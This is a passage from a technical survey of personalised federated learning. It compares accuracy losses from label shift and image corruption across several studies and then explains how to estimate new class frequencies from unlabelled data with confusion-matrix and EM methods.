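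Always guessing a client's most common class would score about 66% at α = 0.1 and 15% at α = 10, averaged over Dirichlet draws. The fine-tuned models beat this baseline by about 22 points at α = 0.1, and corruption removed 7 of those points, or roughly a third. At α = 10, they beat it by about 60 points and lost 17, or a little over a quarter. As a share of the lead over the baseline, the damage from corruption is similar in both cases. The small loss at α = 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuned features withstand corruption well.

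### FedRep, FedRoD, Ditto and kNN-Per

Jiang and Lin also tested methods that personalise a model differently. At α = 10 the accuracies were:

| Method | Own data | Corrupted | Naturally shifted | Out-of-client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 76.3 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 74.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| FedRep | 75.2 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
| FedRoD | 74.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 70.6 |
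| Ditto | 62.5 | 50.8 | 42.7 | 50.8 |
| APFL | 56.1 | 46.8 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

FedAvg did best on every test, so none of these forms of personalisation helped. The clients had little to adapt to, and fine-tuning on a single client's images could make the model overfit. Ditto and APFL, which train a full second model for each client, did much worse than the methods that start from the shared network or keep its feature extractor.

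Their out-of-client losses, 11.7 and 10.9 points, are suspiciously large. To lose this much with an average δ of 12%, Ditto would have to recognise almost every image from the slightly over-represented classes and almost none from the others. Either the class mixes were more uneven than a plain Dirichlet draw would give, or something besides the class mix affected these results. If the mixes were more uneven, the 22-point gap estimated for fine-tuning at α = 10 is also too large.

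Comparing FedRep and FedRoD with fine-tuning helps to test whether label shift lowers accuracy through the extractor or the head. Both methods keep a shared extractor, while fine-tuning can change it for each client. If distorted features caused most of the loss, FedRep and FedRoD should be more accurate than fine-tuning on other clients' images. They were less accurate in every setting below, sometimes only slightly. The figures below are out-of-client accuracy in per cent.

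| Setting | Fine-tuning | FedRep | FedRoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, small network, 10% of clients train in each round | 30.9 | – | 26.8 |
| α = 0.1, small network, 100 clients | 41.8 | – | 29.6 |
| α = 1, ResNet-20 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| α = 1, small transformer | 62.6 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| α = 10, small network | 72.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 |

Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds, so they show only that sharing the extractor doesn't protect against label shift, not that it makes label shift worse. The lack of protection agrees with the head-free tests by Mai and colleagues, in which fine-tuned features still separated the missing classes but the head scored those classes too low.

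kNN-Per gives clearer evidence, because its store of labelled images adds votes without changing any of the global model's weights. With 10% of clients training in each round and α = 0.1, it scored 87.3% on the client's own data and 25.9% on other clients' images. A loss of 61 points without any change to the network can't come from distorted features. The store contains no votes for missing classes, and Jiang and Lin chose how much weight each client gives the votes by what worked best on data like its own. When the class mix is very uneven, that choice favours the votes.

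As in the fine-tuning experiment by Chen and colleagues, missing classes explain only part of the loss, since they cap accuracy at about 50% and the measured 32.6% is well below that. Most of the damage occurs early in fine-tuning. Jiang and Lin varied the number of fine-tuning epochs for personalised models that also used MEMO, a method that adapts a model to each test image. At α = 0.1, going from one epoch to eight lowered out-of-client accuracy only from 28.3% to 27.4%. At α = 1, it fell from 57.8% to 54.1%. This fits the earlier calculation that scores for absent classes fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

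### Both shifts in the same image

A phone owner who moves and also scratches the lens will photograph new animals, and the photos will be unclear. Jiang and Lin imitated this by corrupting the out-of-client images. Together with the other tests, this covers all four combinations of old or new class mix and clean or corrupted images. The accuracies below are percentages for fine-tuned models.

| Network | α | Own data, clean | Own data, corrupted | Other clients, clean | Other clients, corrupted |
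|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.1 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 32.6 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 1 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 46.7 |
| Small transformer | 1 | 82.9 | 55.5 | 62.6 | 38.5 |

For the small network, corruption lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on the client's own data and 5.8 points on other clients' images. The losses from the two shifts look nearly additive, but the model already misclassified two thirds of the other clients' clean images.

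The share of correct answers lost to corruption is more informative. For the small network, it was 8% on the client's own data and 18% on other clients' images. The shares were 19% and 27% for ResNet-20, and 33% and 38% for the transformer. Corruption removed a larger share when the client's usual class mix no longer helped, and the difference was greatest where that mix was most uneven.

Under the combined shift, with corrupted images from other clients, the small network scored 46.4% at α = 1, about 20 points more than at α = 0.1. Differences between clients again mattered more than corruption. FedRep and FedRoD scored about 23% at α = 0.1, slightly below fine-tuning.

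The table also shows that the α above which corruption does more harm than label shift depends on the network. At α = 1, ResNet-20 lost 18 points of accuracy to label shift and 15 to corruption, while the transformer lost 20 to label shift and 27 to corruption. So even when clients are moderately different, a client whose network has little resistance to corruption may lose more accuracy from a damaged lens than from new classes.

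In *BTFL*, Zhou and Liu (2025) argue that existing benchmarks cannot fully evaluate the balance between a client's own distribution and those of other clients. Their benchmark includes all four combinations from the start. It is also stricter, because its external images have labels that are new to the client's model, whereas Jiang and Lin draw theirs from all the classes at other clients.

### Does higher accuracy on the client's own data help after a shift?

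Non-personalised models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on changed images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on test data like its training data and on shifted data. They converted the accuracies with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 93% into 1.5. On this scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10. For foggy images from CIFAR-10-C, a straight line explained 99.0% of the variation among 790 models.

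The line held across different kinds of model, from nearest neighbours to deep networks, and different amounts of training data, but not for every change in appearance. With Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, the figure rose to 93%. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% among models that had 95% accuracy on familiar data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also describes the linear link as common across standard benchmarks and lists this hospital data set and SearchQA as exceptions.

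Jiang and Lin's results at α = 0.1 fit the usual pattern only for changes in appearance. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than FedAvg on the client's own data, corrupted images and naturally shifted images, but far less accurate on other clients' images. Likewise, in the test with 100 clients, FedRoD was better than fine-tuning by 4.0 points on the client's own data, 2.8 on corrupted images and 2.1 on naturally shifted ones, but 12.1 points worse on other clients' images. At α = 10, the methods that did well on the client's own data generally did well on the other three tests too.

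Miller and colleagues' theoretical model helps to explain the difference. It has two classes, equally common before and after the shift, whose inputs form round clouds with the same spread. The classifier is a straight boundary through the point midway between the original clouds. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by a and their spread by g, and may also move the centres in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, then

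Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

With a/g = 0.5, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to 69% and one with 93% falls to 77%, so the better classifier stays ahead. In this model, the classes are equally common and the boundary passes through the midpoint, so only separating the classes better can raise accuracy.

A personalised model can also raise its accuracy by favouring common classes. Suppose 90% of a client's photos show cats and 10% show dogs, and the model reduces each photo to one number. That number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at m for cats and −m for dogs. A larger m means better features. The model can guess "cat" whenever the number is above zero, or it can lower that threshold to suit its client's class mix. The accuracies, in per cent, are then:

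| Model | 90% cats | 50% cats | 90% cats, corrupted so that m halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, threshold at zero | 84 | 84 | 69 |
| m = 1, threshold lowered for 90% cats | 93 | 72 | 88 |
| m = 1.5, threshold at zero | 93 | 93 | 77 |

The last two models have the same accuracy on the client's own data, but differ by 21 points after the class mix changes. The model with weaker features does better under corruption, because guessing "cat" is still often correct. So in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under label shift may or may not move together, depending on whether the features or the preference for common classes changed. Fine-tuning at α = 0.1 probably changed mainly the preference.

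The two accuracies can be negatively correlated even when the class mix stays the same. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can cause this. It may also happen with a personalised model whose client has few images.

Estimating the phone's accuracy from unlabelled photos requires knowing which kind of shift has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that any method that consistently estimates a classifier's error under covariate shift gives a wrong estimate under label shift, and vice versa. This holds even if the method is given the full original distribution and the distribution p(x) of the new inputs.

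### More clients, milder corruption and ImageNet

The main result does not seem to depend on using 20 clients. With 100 clients at α = 0.1, the fine-tuned models of Jiang and Lin lost 7 points to corruption and 41 to label shift. The loss to label shift was smaller than with 20 clients, perhaps because each client had a fifth as many images and so took fewer steps in its single epoch of fine-tuning. FedRoD still lost 57 points. Jiang and Lin consider 20 clients reasonable for a federation of organisations, and they did not use more in the main experiment because CIFAR-10.1 would give each of 100 clients only about 20 images.

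The choice of corruption severity matters more. Level 5 is the harshest level, and a milder corruption would reverse the order of the two shifts only among clients that are more alike. At α = 1, the personalised models with MEMO scored 77.8% at level 1 and 66.9% at level 5. The out-of-client test is also extreme, since an owner's habits rarely change suddenly to match the average of everyone else's.

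The benchmark has no label-shift test on ImageNet. Jiang and Lin reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R for the shifted tests, all with each client's usual class mix. At α = 0.1, a fine-tuned ResNet-20 scored 77.8% on ordinary images, 16.5% on ImageNet-A, 31.0% on ImageNet-V2 and 64.5% on ImageNet-R. The higher score on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2 is surprising because ImageNet-R's images differ much more from the original photos, so the two column headings may be swapped.

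Whichever way round they belong, the losses range from 13 to 61 points, compared with 7 for natural shift on CIFAR-10 at the same α. They are larger partly because these test sets are harder, especially ImageNet-A, and partly because there are more classes. With 86 classes and α = 0.1, the chance that two of a client's images show the same class is about 11%, the same as with ten classes and α = 10, so the class mix helps much less when an image is unclear. A low α alone therefore does not ensure that a personalised model will withstand changes in appearance. The ImageNet results don't include an out-of-client test, so they can't show whether label shift would have caused even larger losses.

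The networks are also small by current standards, the largest being a ResNet-20 four times the usual width, and Jiang and Lin trained them from scratch. A network pretrained on a large and varied set of images might lose much less accuracy to corruption. It could still lose a lot to label shift if each client fine-tuned it on only a few classes, as Mai and colleagues' results suggest. Their pretrained networks became much less accurate on classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

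## Evidence from real client data and from later studies

Jiang and Lin's clients differed only in class mix, but real users also differ in handwriting, cameras and surroundings. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models for such users in Motley, their 2022 benchmark, and later studies tested personalised versions of large pretrained models on classes from other clients. Most of these studies also found that personalisation raises accuracy on a client's own data and lowers it on other clients' data. Very few used timestamped examples, so there is little evidence on how much a real client's data change over time.

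### Fine-tuning for real users

Motley's four phone-style data sets group examples by the person who produced them. Each EMNIST client is a person who handwrote characters, and each Landmarks client is a photographer. On the two text data sets, Stack Overflow and TedMulti, the model predicts the next word. Each test client fine-tuned the global model on half of its examples and tested it on the other half. Accuracy is in per cent.

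| Data set | Examples per client, average | Global model | After fine-tuning | Clients that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 198 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 5.2% |
| Landmarks | 130 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 5.6% |
| Stack Overflow | 397 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 14% |
| TedMulti | 113 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 40% |

Clients that trained alone from scratch reached only 59.4% accuracy on EMNIST and 17.3% on Landmarks, so fine-tuning did well because it started from the global model. Fine-tuning also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, from 10 to 6 points on EMNIST and from 16 to 11 on Landmarks.

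Wu and colleagues then tested each personalised model on examples drawn at random from all the test clients. They repeated this after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 epochs of fine-tuning. More epochs raised accuracy on the client's own data and lowered it on the pooled examples. kNN-Per's trade-off between the two accuracies was similar to or better than fine-tuning's. HypCluster, which trains several global models and lets each client pick the one that fits its data best, seemed to have a worse trade-off.

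This pooled test mixes label shift with changes in appearance. For an EMNIST client, the pooled examples contain characters in different proportions and in other people's handwriting. If the fine-tuned model misclassifies a stranger's 7, the cause may be that its own client rarely writes a 7 or that the stranger writes it differently. The fall in accuracy therefore can't be used to measure the damage from label shift alone, whereas the result of Jiang and Lin's out-of-client test can. Researchers could separate the two causes by choosing pooled examples that match the client's own class mix, so that any remaining loss would come from appearance.

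### Rules for accepting a personalised model

Because fine-tuning made some clients' models worse, Wu and colleagues suggest that a client should use its fine-tuned model only under certain conditions. One option is to fine-tune only if the client has enough data, since the clients that lost accuracy tended to have few examples. Another is to accept the fine-tuned model only if

accuracy of the fine-tuned model − accuracy of the global model > m,

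where the client measures both accuracies on its own held-back examples and m is a margin chosen in advance.

The margin has to allow for noise. A typical Landmarks client has about 65 test photos, so a measured accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 5 points. A larger margin rejects more models that scored well only by chance, but also some that are better.

Wu and colleagues hope that such rules will also keep out models that generalise poorly. The rules can catch overfitting, but they are unlikely to catch a model that will fail after a label shift, because the held-back examples usually have the same class mix as the training examples. Most of Jiang and Lin's clients at α = 0.1 would probably have accepted their fine-tuned models, even though these were only half as accurate as the global model on other clients' images. A client could add a second condition based on class-balanced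 accuracy, but it could not measure accuracy on classes missing from its own data.

### Clients with two classes each

Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients in several ways. They trained a small network with FedAvg for 100 rounds and measured accuracy before and after each client's five epochs of local training. Their pooled test combines all the clients' test sets and, because every image comes from CIFAR-10, differs from a client's own test set only in its class mix.

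| How the clients differ | Global model | After local training, own data | After local training, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class mix | 64.83 | 58.83 | 59.07 |
| Dirichlet split | 62.31 | 64.87 | 49.63 |
| Two classes each | 31.05 | 87.96 | 17.48 |

With two classes per client, the accuracy ceiling predicts the pooled result almost exactly. Two of the ten classes make up 20% of the pooled images, which gives 0.2 × 87.96% = 17.6%. For clients that trained alone, the same calculation gives 17.1%, and Hussaini and colleagues measured 17.0%.

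The models did not always forget the other classes completely. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, local training lowered pooled accuracy from 85.8% to 30.0%. A model that can identify only two digits would score at most about 20%, so these models still correctly classified about 13% of images of digits their clients lacked, though this varied a lot between runs.

The Dirichlet split, which Hussaini and colleagues illustrate at α = 1, is much milder. Local training raised accuracy on the client's own data by 2.6 points and lowered it on pooled data by 12.7. Label shift caused only part of that loss, since local training still lowered accuracy by about 6 points when every client had the same class mix, probably because the small data sets led to overfitting. A better measure of label shift is the gap between the same model's accuracy on the client's own data and on pooled data.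 That gap is 15.2 points, close to the 18 that Jiang and Lin found at α = 1.

Hussaini and colleagues also tried averaging each client's parameters with those of the new global model. With equal weights and two classes per client, the averaged model scored 85.7% on the client's own data and 23.1% on pooled data. When the client's parameters had a weight of 10%, it scored 48.3% and 33.9%. After another five epochs of local training, both versions fell to about 17% on pooled data, so averaging helps only if the client uses the averaged model without training it further.

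### Whether pretrained models lose less

The networks in those experiments were small and learned only from the clients' images. Many recent studies start instead from CLIP, a model pretrained on a large number of captioned images. To classify a photo, CLIP compares its image encoder's vector for the photo with its text encoder's vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose phrase matches best. The phrase vectors act as the head, so CLIP can score "hedgehog" even if no client ever held a photo of one.

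Prompt tuning keeps both encoders fixed and trains a few extra input vectors, called a prompt, which can replace the words "a photo of a". Clients can average their prompts, keep them private, or combine shared and private ones.

In *FedMGP*, Bo, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods on nine data sets. They trained on half of each data set's classes, which they divided among the clients without overlap. They then tested each client's model on its own classes, on other clients' classes, and on the half that no client had trained on. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

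| Method | Own classes | Other clients' classes | Classes new to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL (one shared prompt) | 71.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| FedPGP | 84.3 | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| FedMGP | 93.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| PromptFolio | 96.0 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| FedOTP | 92.5 | 16.8 | 31.7 |

Personalised models that start from a pretrained model can lose little accuracy on other clients' classes, but some lose a lot. FedPGP scored higher than the shared prompt on the client's own classes and no worse on other clients' classes, while FedOTP scored 76 points lower on other clients' classes than on the client's own. All these methods use CLIP, so the comparison can't show how much they would have lost without pretraining.

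Distorted image features can't explain FedOTP's loss, because the method trains only text prompts, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Personalized Federated Learning via Dual-Prompt Optimization and Cross Fusion*, and leaves the image encoder fixed. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on clients' own data. On that usual test, FedOTP looks like a clear improvement, averaging 93.1% against 78.8% for a shared prompt.

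Two further experiments by Bo and colleagues, on three of the data sets, suggest that the loss grows with the number of parameters a client can fit to its own data and shrinks as clients share more of them. Lengthening FedMGP's prompts from 2 to 16 vectors barely changed accuracy on the client's own classes (96.9% and 97.6%) but lowered it on other clients' classes from 73.2% to 57.5%. When each client sent four of its five groups of prompts to the server instead of one, accuracy on other clients' classes rose from 69.2% to 79.4%, while accuracy on its own classes fell from 97.9% to 86.8%.

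FedOTP and PromptFolio both did worse on other clients' classes than on classes new to everyone, although the shared part of their training covered other clients' classes and not the new ones. The list of class names that CLIP chooses from may explain this. Tests on new classes usually list only the new names, so the model can't mistake an image from a new class for one of its client's own classes. If the list for other clients' classes also includes the client's own, the model can wrongly choose one of those. Scores on new classes may therefore understate the drop in accuracy in an app where the model always chooses from every class.

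*BLEND* (Abdisarabshali, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on clients' own data and on classes new to every client, averaged over ten data sets. CLIP without further training scored 68.2% on clients' own data and 73.9% on new classes, while PromptFolio scored 85.8% and 50.8%. The paper's method, also called BLEND, reached 92.9% and 74.6% by combining a shared image vector with a personal one that has a weight of only 9%. But it was less accurate on new classes than CLIP without further training on four of the ten data sets.

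Results for the same method also vary between studies. Ghiasvand, Alizadeh and Pedarsani (2025) observe that most prompt-tuning methods generalise poorly to unseen classes. Their alternative, *pFedMMA*, adds small trainable layers to CLIP and shares only part of them. They report that it achieved the best balance among the methods they compared. In Abdisarabshali and colleagues' tests, however, the harmonic mean of pFedMMA's accuracies on clients' own classes and on new classes was 71.5%, barely above the 70.7% for CLIP without further training.

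### Tests with other models and data

The same trade-off appears outside CLIP. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that several methods improved personalised accuracy but lowered accuracy on held-out data, or did the reverse. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that most personalised methods lost a lot of accuracy on tasks their clients had not trained on. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of human activity recognition, tests the effect of missing classes directly by removing a class from a client's training data and then testing the personalised model on that class.

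Lin and colleagues measured two existing methods immediately before and after personalisation. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.3, the methods gained 7 to 13 points on clients' own data and lost 7 to 13 on a test of all classes. On FedRS, a collection of remote sensing images, a method called FedETF gained 15.8 points and lost 25.3. The methods lost this much even though personalisation changed only the classifier. With Lin and colleagues' own method, which limits the influence of each client's data, personalisation on CIFAR-100 lost only 0.3 points on all classes but gained only 0.1 on clients' own data.

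A high score on all clients' pooled test data doesn't always mean that the personalised models are robust. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (Liang and Tay, 2026) reports scores of 79.1% on clients' own CIFAR-10 images and 75.7% on all clients' pooled test images, at α = 0.3. The method generates each client's model from a summary of that client's data, but for the pooled test, Liang and Tay generated new models from the average of all the summaries. The 3.5-point gap is therefore between personalised models and models meant for everyone, so it doesn't show how a client's own model would do on other clients' images.

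### How much the data have to change

The break-even calculation for Jiang and Lin's models also applies to these studies. If a personalised model scores g points higher than a shared model on a client's own data and l points lower on some other data, it scores higher overall as long as the other data make up less than g / (g + l) of new examples.

The table applies this to the results above. For the CLIP methods, the shared model is PromptFL and the other data come from other clients' classes. For FedETF, the shared model is FedETF's own classifier before personalisation.

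| Model and clients | Gain on own data | Loss on other data | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training, CIFAR-10, two classes each | 56.9 | 13.6 | 81% |
| Local training, CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split | 2.6 | 12.7 | 17% |
| FedETF, remote sensing | 15.8 | 25.3 | 38% |
| FedOTP, CLIP | 21.3 | 54.9 | 28% |
| PromptFolio, CLIP | 24.8 | 32.0 | 44% |
| FedMGP, CLIP | 22.0 | 3.2 | 87% |

Of the two CIFAR-10 groups, the clients with two classes each can tolerate the larger change in class mix, even though their models forget the other eight classes. Their global model was only 31% accurate, so their personalised models can lose a lot of accuracy before they do worse than it. With the Dirichlet split, the global model was already good and local training added little, so even a modest change in the class mix makes the personalised models less accurate than the global one.

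### How often class mixes change after deployment

Little is known about whether real clients reach these shares. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, the only Motley data set with dates. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on each user's older posts and tested on newer ones, and average accuracy still rose from 26.9% to 28.2%. Changes between the older and newer posts may have reduced the benefit for the average user but did not cancel it. The size of any reduction is unknown because there is no randomly split version of the same test for comparison. The gain on TedMulti, the other text data set, was even smaller despite a random split, so the small gain on Stack Overflow may be due to the task rather than to time. The test also covers only next-word prediction, and the mix of classes in a photo app may change faster or more slowly.

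Other studies simulate change over time. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) uses a software toolkit that can isolate classes or swap labels to create changing versions of public data sets. *FedMedICL* (2024), a benchmark for medical imaging, varies the patient groups at each simulated hospital over time and also introduces new diseases, which it treats as a label shift. These simulations let researchers compare methods under the same change. But the researchers decide what changes and when, so the results can't show how often such changes occur in real hospitals.

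Some changes may also be less new than they seem. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Instance-wise Personalized Federated Learning via Semi-Implicit Bayesian Prompt Tuning* that one client's data may already come from several devices, places and times. If a phone holds photos from a whole year, the next winter is less of a shift than it would be if the photos were all from July.

To measure how much clients' class mixes change over time, researchers would need dated and labelled examples from the same clients over a long period. They could then calculate δ, the share of examples that would have to change class to turn one month's mix into the next, and compare it with δ between clients. Out-of-client and pooled tests are realistic substitutes for label shift over time only if the two values are similar. If a typical owner's mix changes by 5% in a year while two owners differ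 by 70%, those tests greatly exaggerate the usual risk, though they may still be realistic for an owner whose mix changes sharply, such as one who takes a job at a stable.

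## Estimating new class frequencies without labels

A phone can correct its model for a new class mix q(y) by adding log(q(y)/p(y)) to each class score, where p(y) is the class mix in training. Without labels, it must first estimate q(y). It can do this from the model's predictions if each animal still looks the same, because the model then confuses each animal with the others at the same rates as before. Measuring those rates requires labelled photos of every animal, which many clients in a personalised federation lack.

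### Working back from the model's predictions

Suppose that, on held-out labelled photos, a model labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs "cat". The owner then takes new photos, and the model labels 34% of them "cat". Some of these are misclassified dogs, so 34% is not the share of cats. If q is that share, then

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34,

which gives q = 20%. Out of 100 new photos, the model labels 18 of the 20 cats and 16 of the 80 dogs "cat".

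Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation. For more classes, let r list the share of new photos that the model assigns to each class, and let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of class j that the model labels i. The new class mix q solves Cq = r, so q = C⁻¹r. The method uses only the model's predicted labels and allows for a model that is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

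The method requires that each class look the same in the new photos as in the labelled data. Every class in the new photos must also occur in the labelled data, and C must have an inverse. C has no inverse if, for example, the model labels half of the cats and half of the dogs "cat". The model then labels half of the new photos "cat" whatever the mix of cats and dogs, so the mix cannot be estimated from its predictions.

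Chance can also produce impossible estimates. If all 100 new photos show dogs, the model labels about 20 of them "cat". If it happens to label only 13 "cat", the estimated share of cats is −10%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero.

### Expectation-maximisation

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels. The procedure applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the true labels, are missing.

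1. Take the training class mix as the first guess.
2. Correct the probabilities of every new photo as if the current guess were the true class mix.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the new photos. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the model in the example trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Then 82% of the photos it labels "cat" show cats (90 out of 110), as do 11% of those it labels "dog" (10 out of 90). If the model gives each photo one of these two probabilities of showing a cat, the successive estimates of the share of cats in the new photos are 50%, 35%, 28% and 25%, and they approach 20%, the same answer as before.

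Real models give each photo its own probability, and EM can use this extra information. *A unified view of label shift estimation* reports that EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method's, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when EM used average probabilities for each predicted label, as in the example, instead of each photo's own.

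EM also depends on those probabilities being right. If an overconfident model gives 95% and 5% where the correct values are 82% and 11%, EM estimates 32% cats instead of 20%. At 100% and 0%, the estimate would be 34%, which is the share of photos the model labels "cat". *A unified view of label shift estimation* proves that the error has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of new photos. The second depends on the calibration error, and more unlabelled photos do not reduce it.

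Alexandari and colleagues found that EM outperformed confusion-matrix methods across several data sets after they calibrated the model with an offset for each class. Saerens and colleagues had warned that EM might stop at a local maximum that was not the global one. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood, which EM maximises, is concave, so every local maximum is a global one.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. When the first class made up 10% of the new data, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. When it made up 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods gave estimates too close to an even mix, probably because the network was more accurate and more confident on its training data than on new data, and the researchers had also used the training data to measure the confusion matrix.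 Lipton and colleagues measure it on held-out data instead. This precaution is even more important for a personalised model that has nearly memorised a few hundred photos.

A rough estimate can still improve accuracy. At a true share of 10%, the network's accuracy was 90.1% without correction, 93.6% with the EM estimate and 94.0% with the true mix.

### How many photos the estimate needs

In the cat and dog example, the estimated share of cats has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 new photos and 2 points with 1,000. If the model labelled 60% of cats and 40% of dogs as cats, the standard errors would be 25 and 8 points. The calculation divides by the difference between these two rates, which is small for a weak model, so chance variation in its predictions has a larger effect on the estimate.

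Errors in the confusion matrix also affect the estimate, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify them. If the phone measured the 20% error rate on only ten held-out dogs, that rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which adds an error of about 14 points to the estimated share of cats. Taking more new photos does not reduce this error.

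Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound for the ratios w(y) = q(y)/p(y). With n labelled photos, m new ones, k classes and a constant c, the estimate ŵ satisfies, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, whose entries are now shares of all labelled photos. It is zero if the model cannot tell some classes apart, and it cannot exceed the share of the rarest class. A phone whose labelled photos are 0.1% hedgehogs therefore has a σ of at most 0.001, however good its model is.

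The bound applies only if the number of labelled photos, n, is larger than 80 log n / σ². For ten equally common animals and a perfect model, n must be about 91,000, which is more than CIFAR-10 contains. If the rarest animal has a share of 1%, n must be at least 13 million. These are worst-case figures. Saerens and colleagues used EM with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 new examples and came within 5 percentage points of the true class frequencies, but with only two classes, both common in training.

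An owner who takes ten photos a day needs more than three months to collect 1,000, and the class mix may change again in that time. Lipton and colleagues note that when estimates come from a sliding window of recent data, a longer window reduces chance error but makes the estimate less current.

If the class mix hasn't changed, correcting for an estimated change only adds error. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the model only if a test detects a shift. The test that Saerens and colleagues derived from the likelihood detected each of their eight changed mixes in all ten runs and gave no false alarms.

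### What personalisation breaks

Now suppose the owner also starts photographing hedgehogs, which were not in the phone's training data. The personalised model labels every photo "cat" or "dog", and labels 55% of hedgehogs "cat". If it labels 34% of the new photos "cat", those new photos could be 20% cats and 80% dogs, or 60% dogs and 40% hedgehogs.

The phone has no labelled hedgehogs, so it cannot measure the 55%, and the hedgehog column of its confusion matrix is missing. Even if another client supplied that column, the row for the prediction "hedgehog" would contain only zeros, so the matrix would have no inverse and both mixes would fit the predictions equally well. At α = 0.1, a typical phone lacks about half of the columns.

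Lipton and colleagues offer several remedies for a matrix without an inverse, but they help less here:

- Average probabilities can replace labels. This works for a class that the model never ranks first, provided the model gives it a higher probability on its own photos than on photos of other classes. The phone still needs labelled hedgehogs to measure those averages.
- Merging hedgehogs with dogs gives a smaller matrix that has an inverse. But the model labels 20% of dogs and 55% of hedgehogs "cat", so the error rate of the merged class changes with the number of hedgehogs in it.
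- A pseudo-inverse selects one of the mixes that fit the predictions. The choice follows a mathematical convention, with no evidence that this mix is the right one.

As a safeguard, the algorithm leaves the weights unchanged if σ is below a chosen threshold. A phone with missing classes would always trigger this safeguard and get no correction.

Using the global model and pooling the clients' statistics can avoid both problems. The global model can still predict "hedgehog", and clients with hedgehog photos can measure how it labels them. Each client would count how often the global model gives each label to each animal in its held-out photos, and the server would add up the counts. For ten animals, a client would send 100 numbers. In a Dirichlet split, where clients differ only in class mix, the summed counts give a valid estimate of the global model's error rates at every client.

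The phone would then run the global model on its new photos, solve for the class mix, and correct that model's scores. It couldn't correct the personalised model in the same way, because no finite correction exists for that model's hedgehog score.

Real clients' photos also differ in appearance, so the pooled error rates are averages that may be wrong for a particular phone. Pooling doesn't help with animals that are new to every client, and photos of these animals distort the estimated shares of the known ones.

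### Why corrupted images bias the estimate

Corruption changes how often the model confuses one class with another, so the old confusion matrix no longer applies. Suppose cats still make up 20% of the photos, but a scratched lens makes the model label only 60% of cats and 10% of dogs as cats. The model then labels 20% of all photos as cats. Solving the equation with the original rates of 90% and 20% gives an estimated cat share of 0%.

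Correcting the model with this estimate rules out "cat" for every photo. Accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, and every cat photo goes into the dog album. Taking more photos would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Bao and colleagues point out that EM and black-box shift estimation both depend heavily on p(x|y) staying the same.

The predicted labels alone may not reveal a change other than label shift. If the classifier labels 90% of cat photos and 20% of the other animal's photos "cat", any share of "cat" labels between 20% and 90% is consistent with some class mix. Lipton and colleagues propose a stricter check, which weights the labelled photos by the estimated ratios and compares their average features with those of the new photos. If label shift is the only change, the two averages should differ only by sampling error. If they differ by more, the phone can skip the correction, but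 the check doesn't supply the right class mix.

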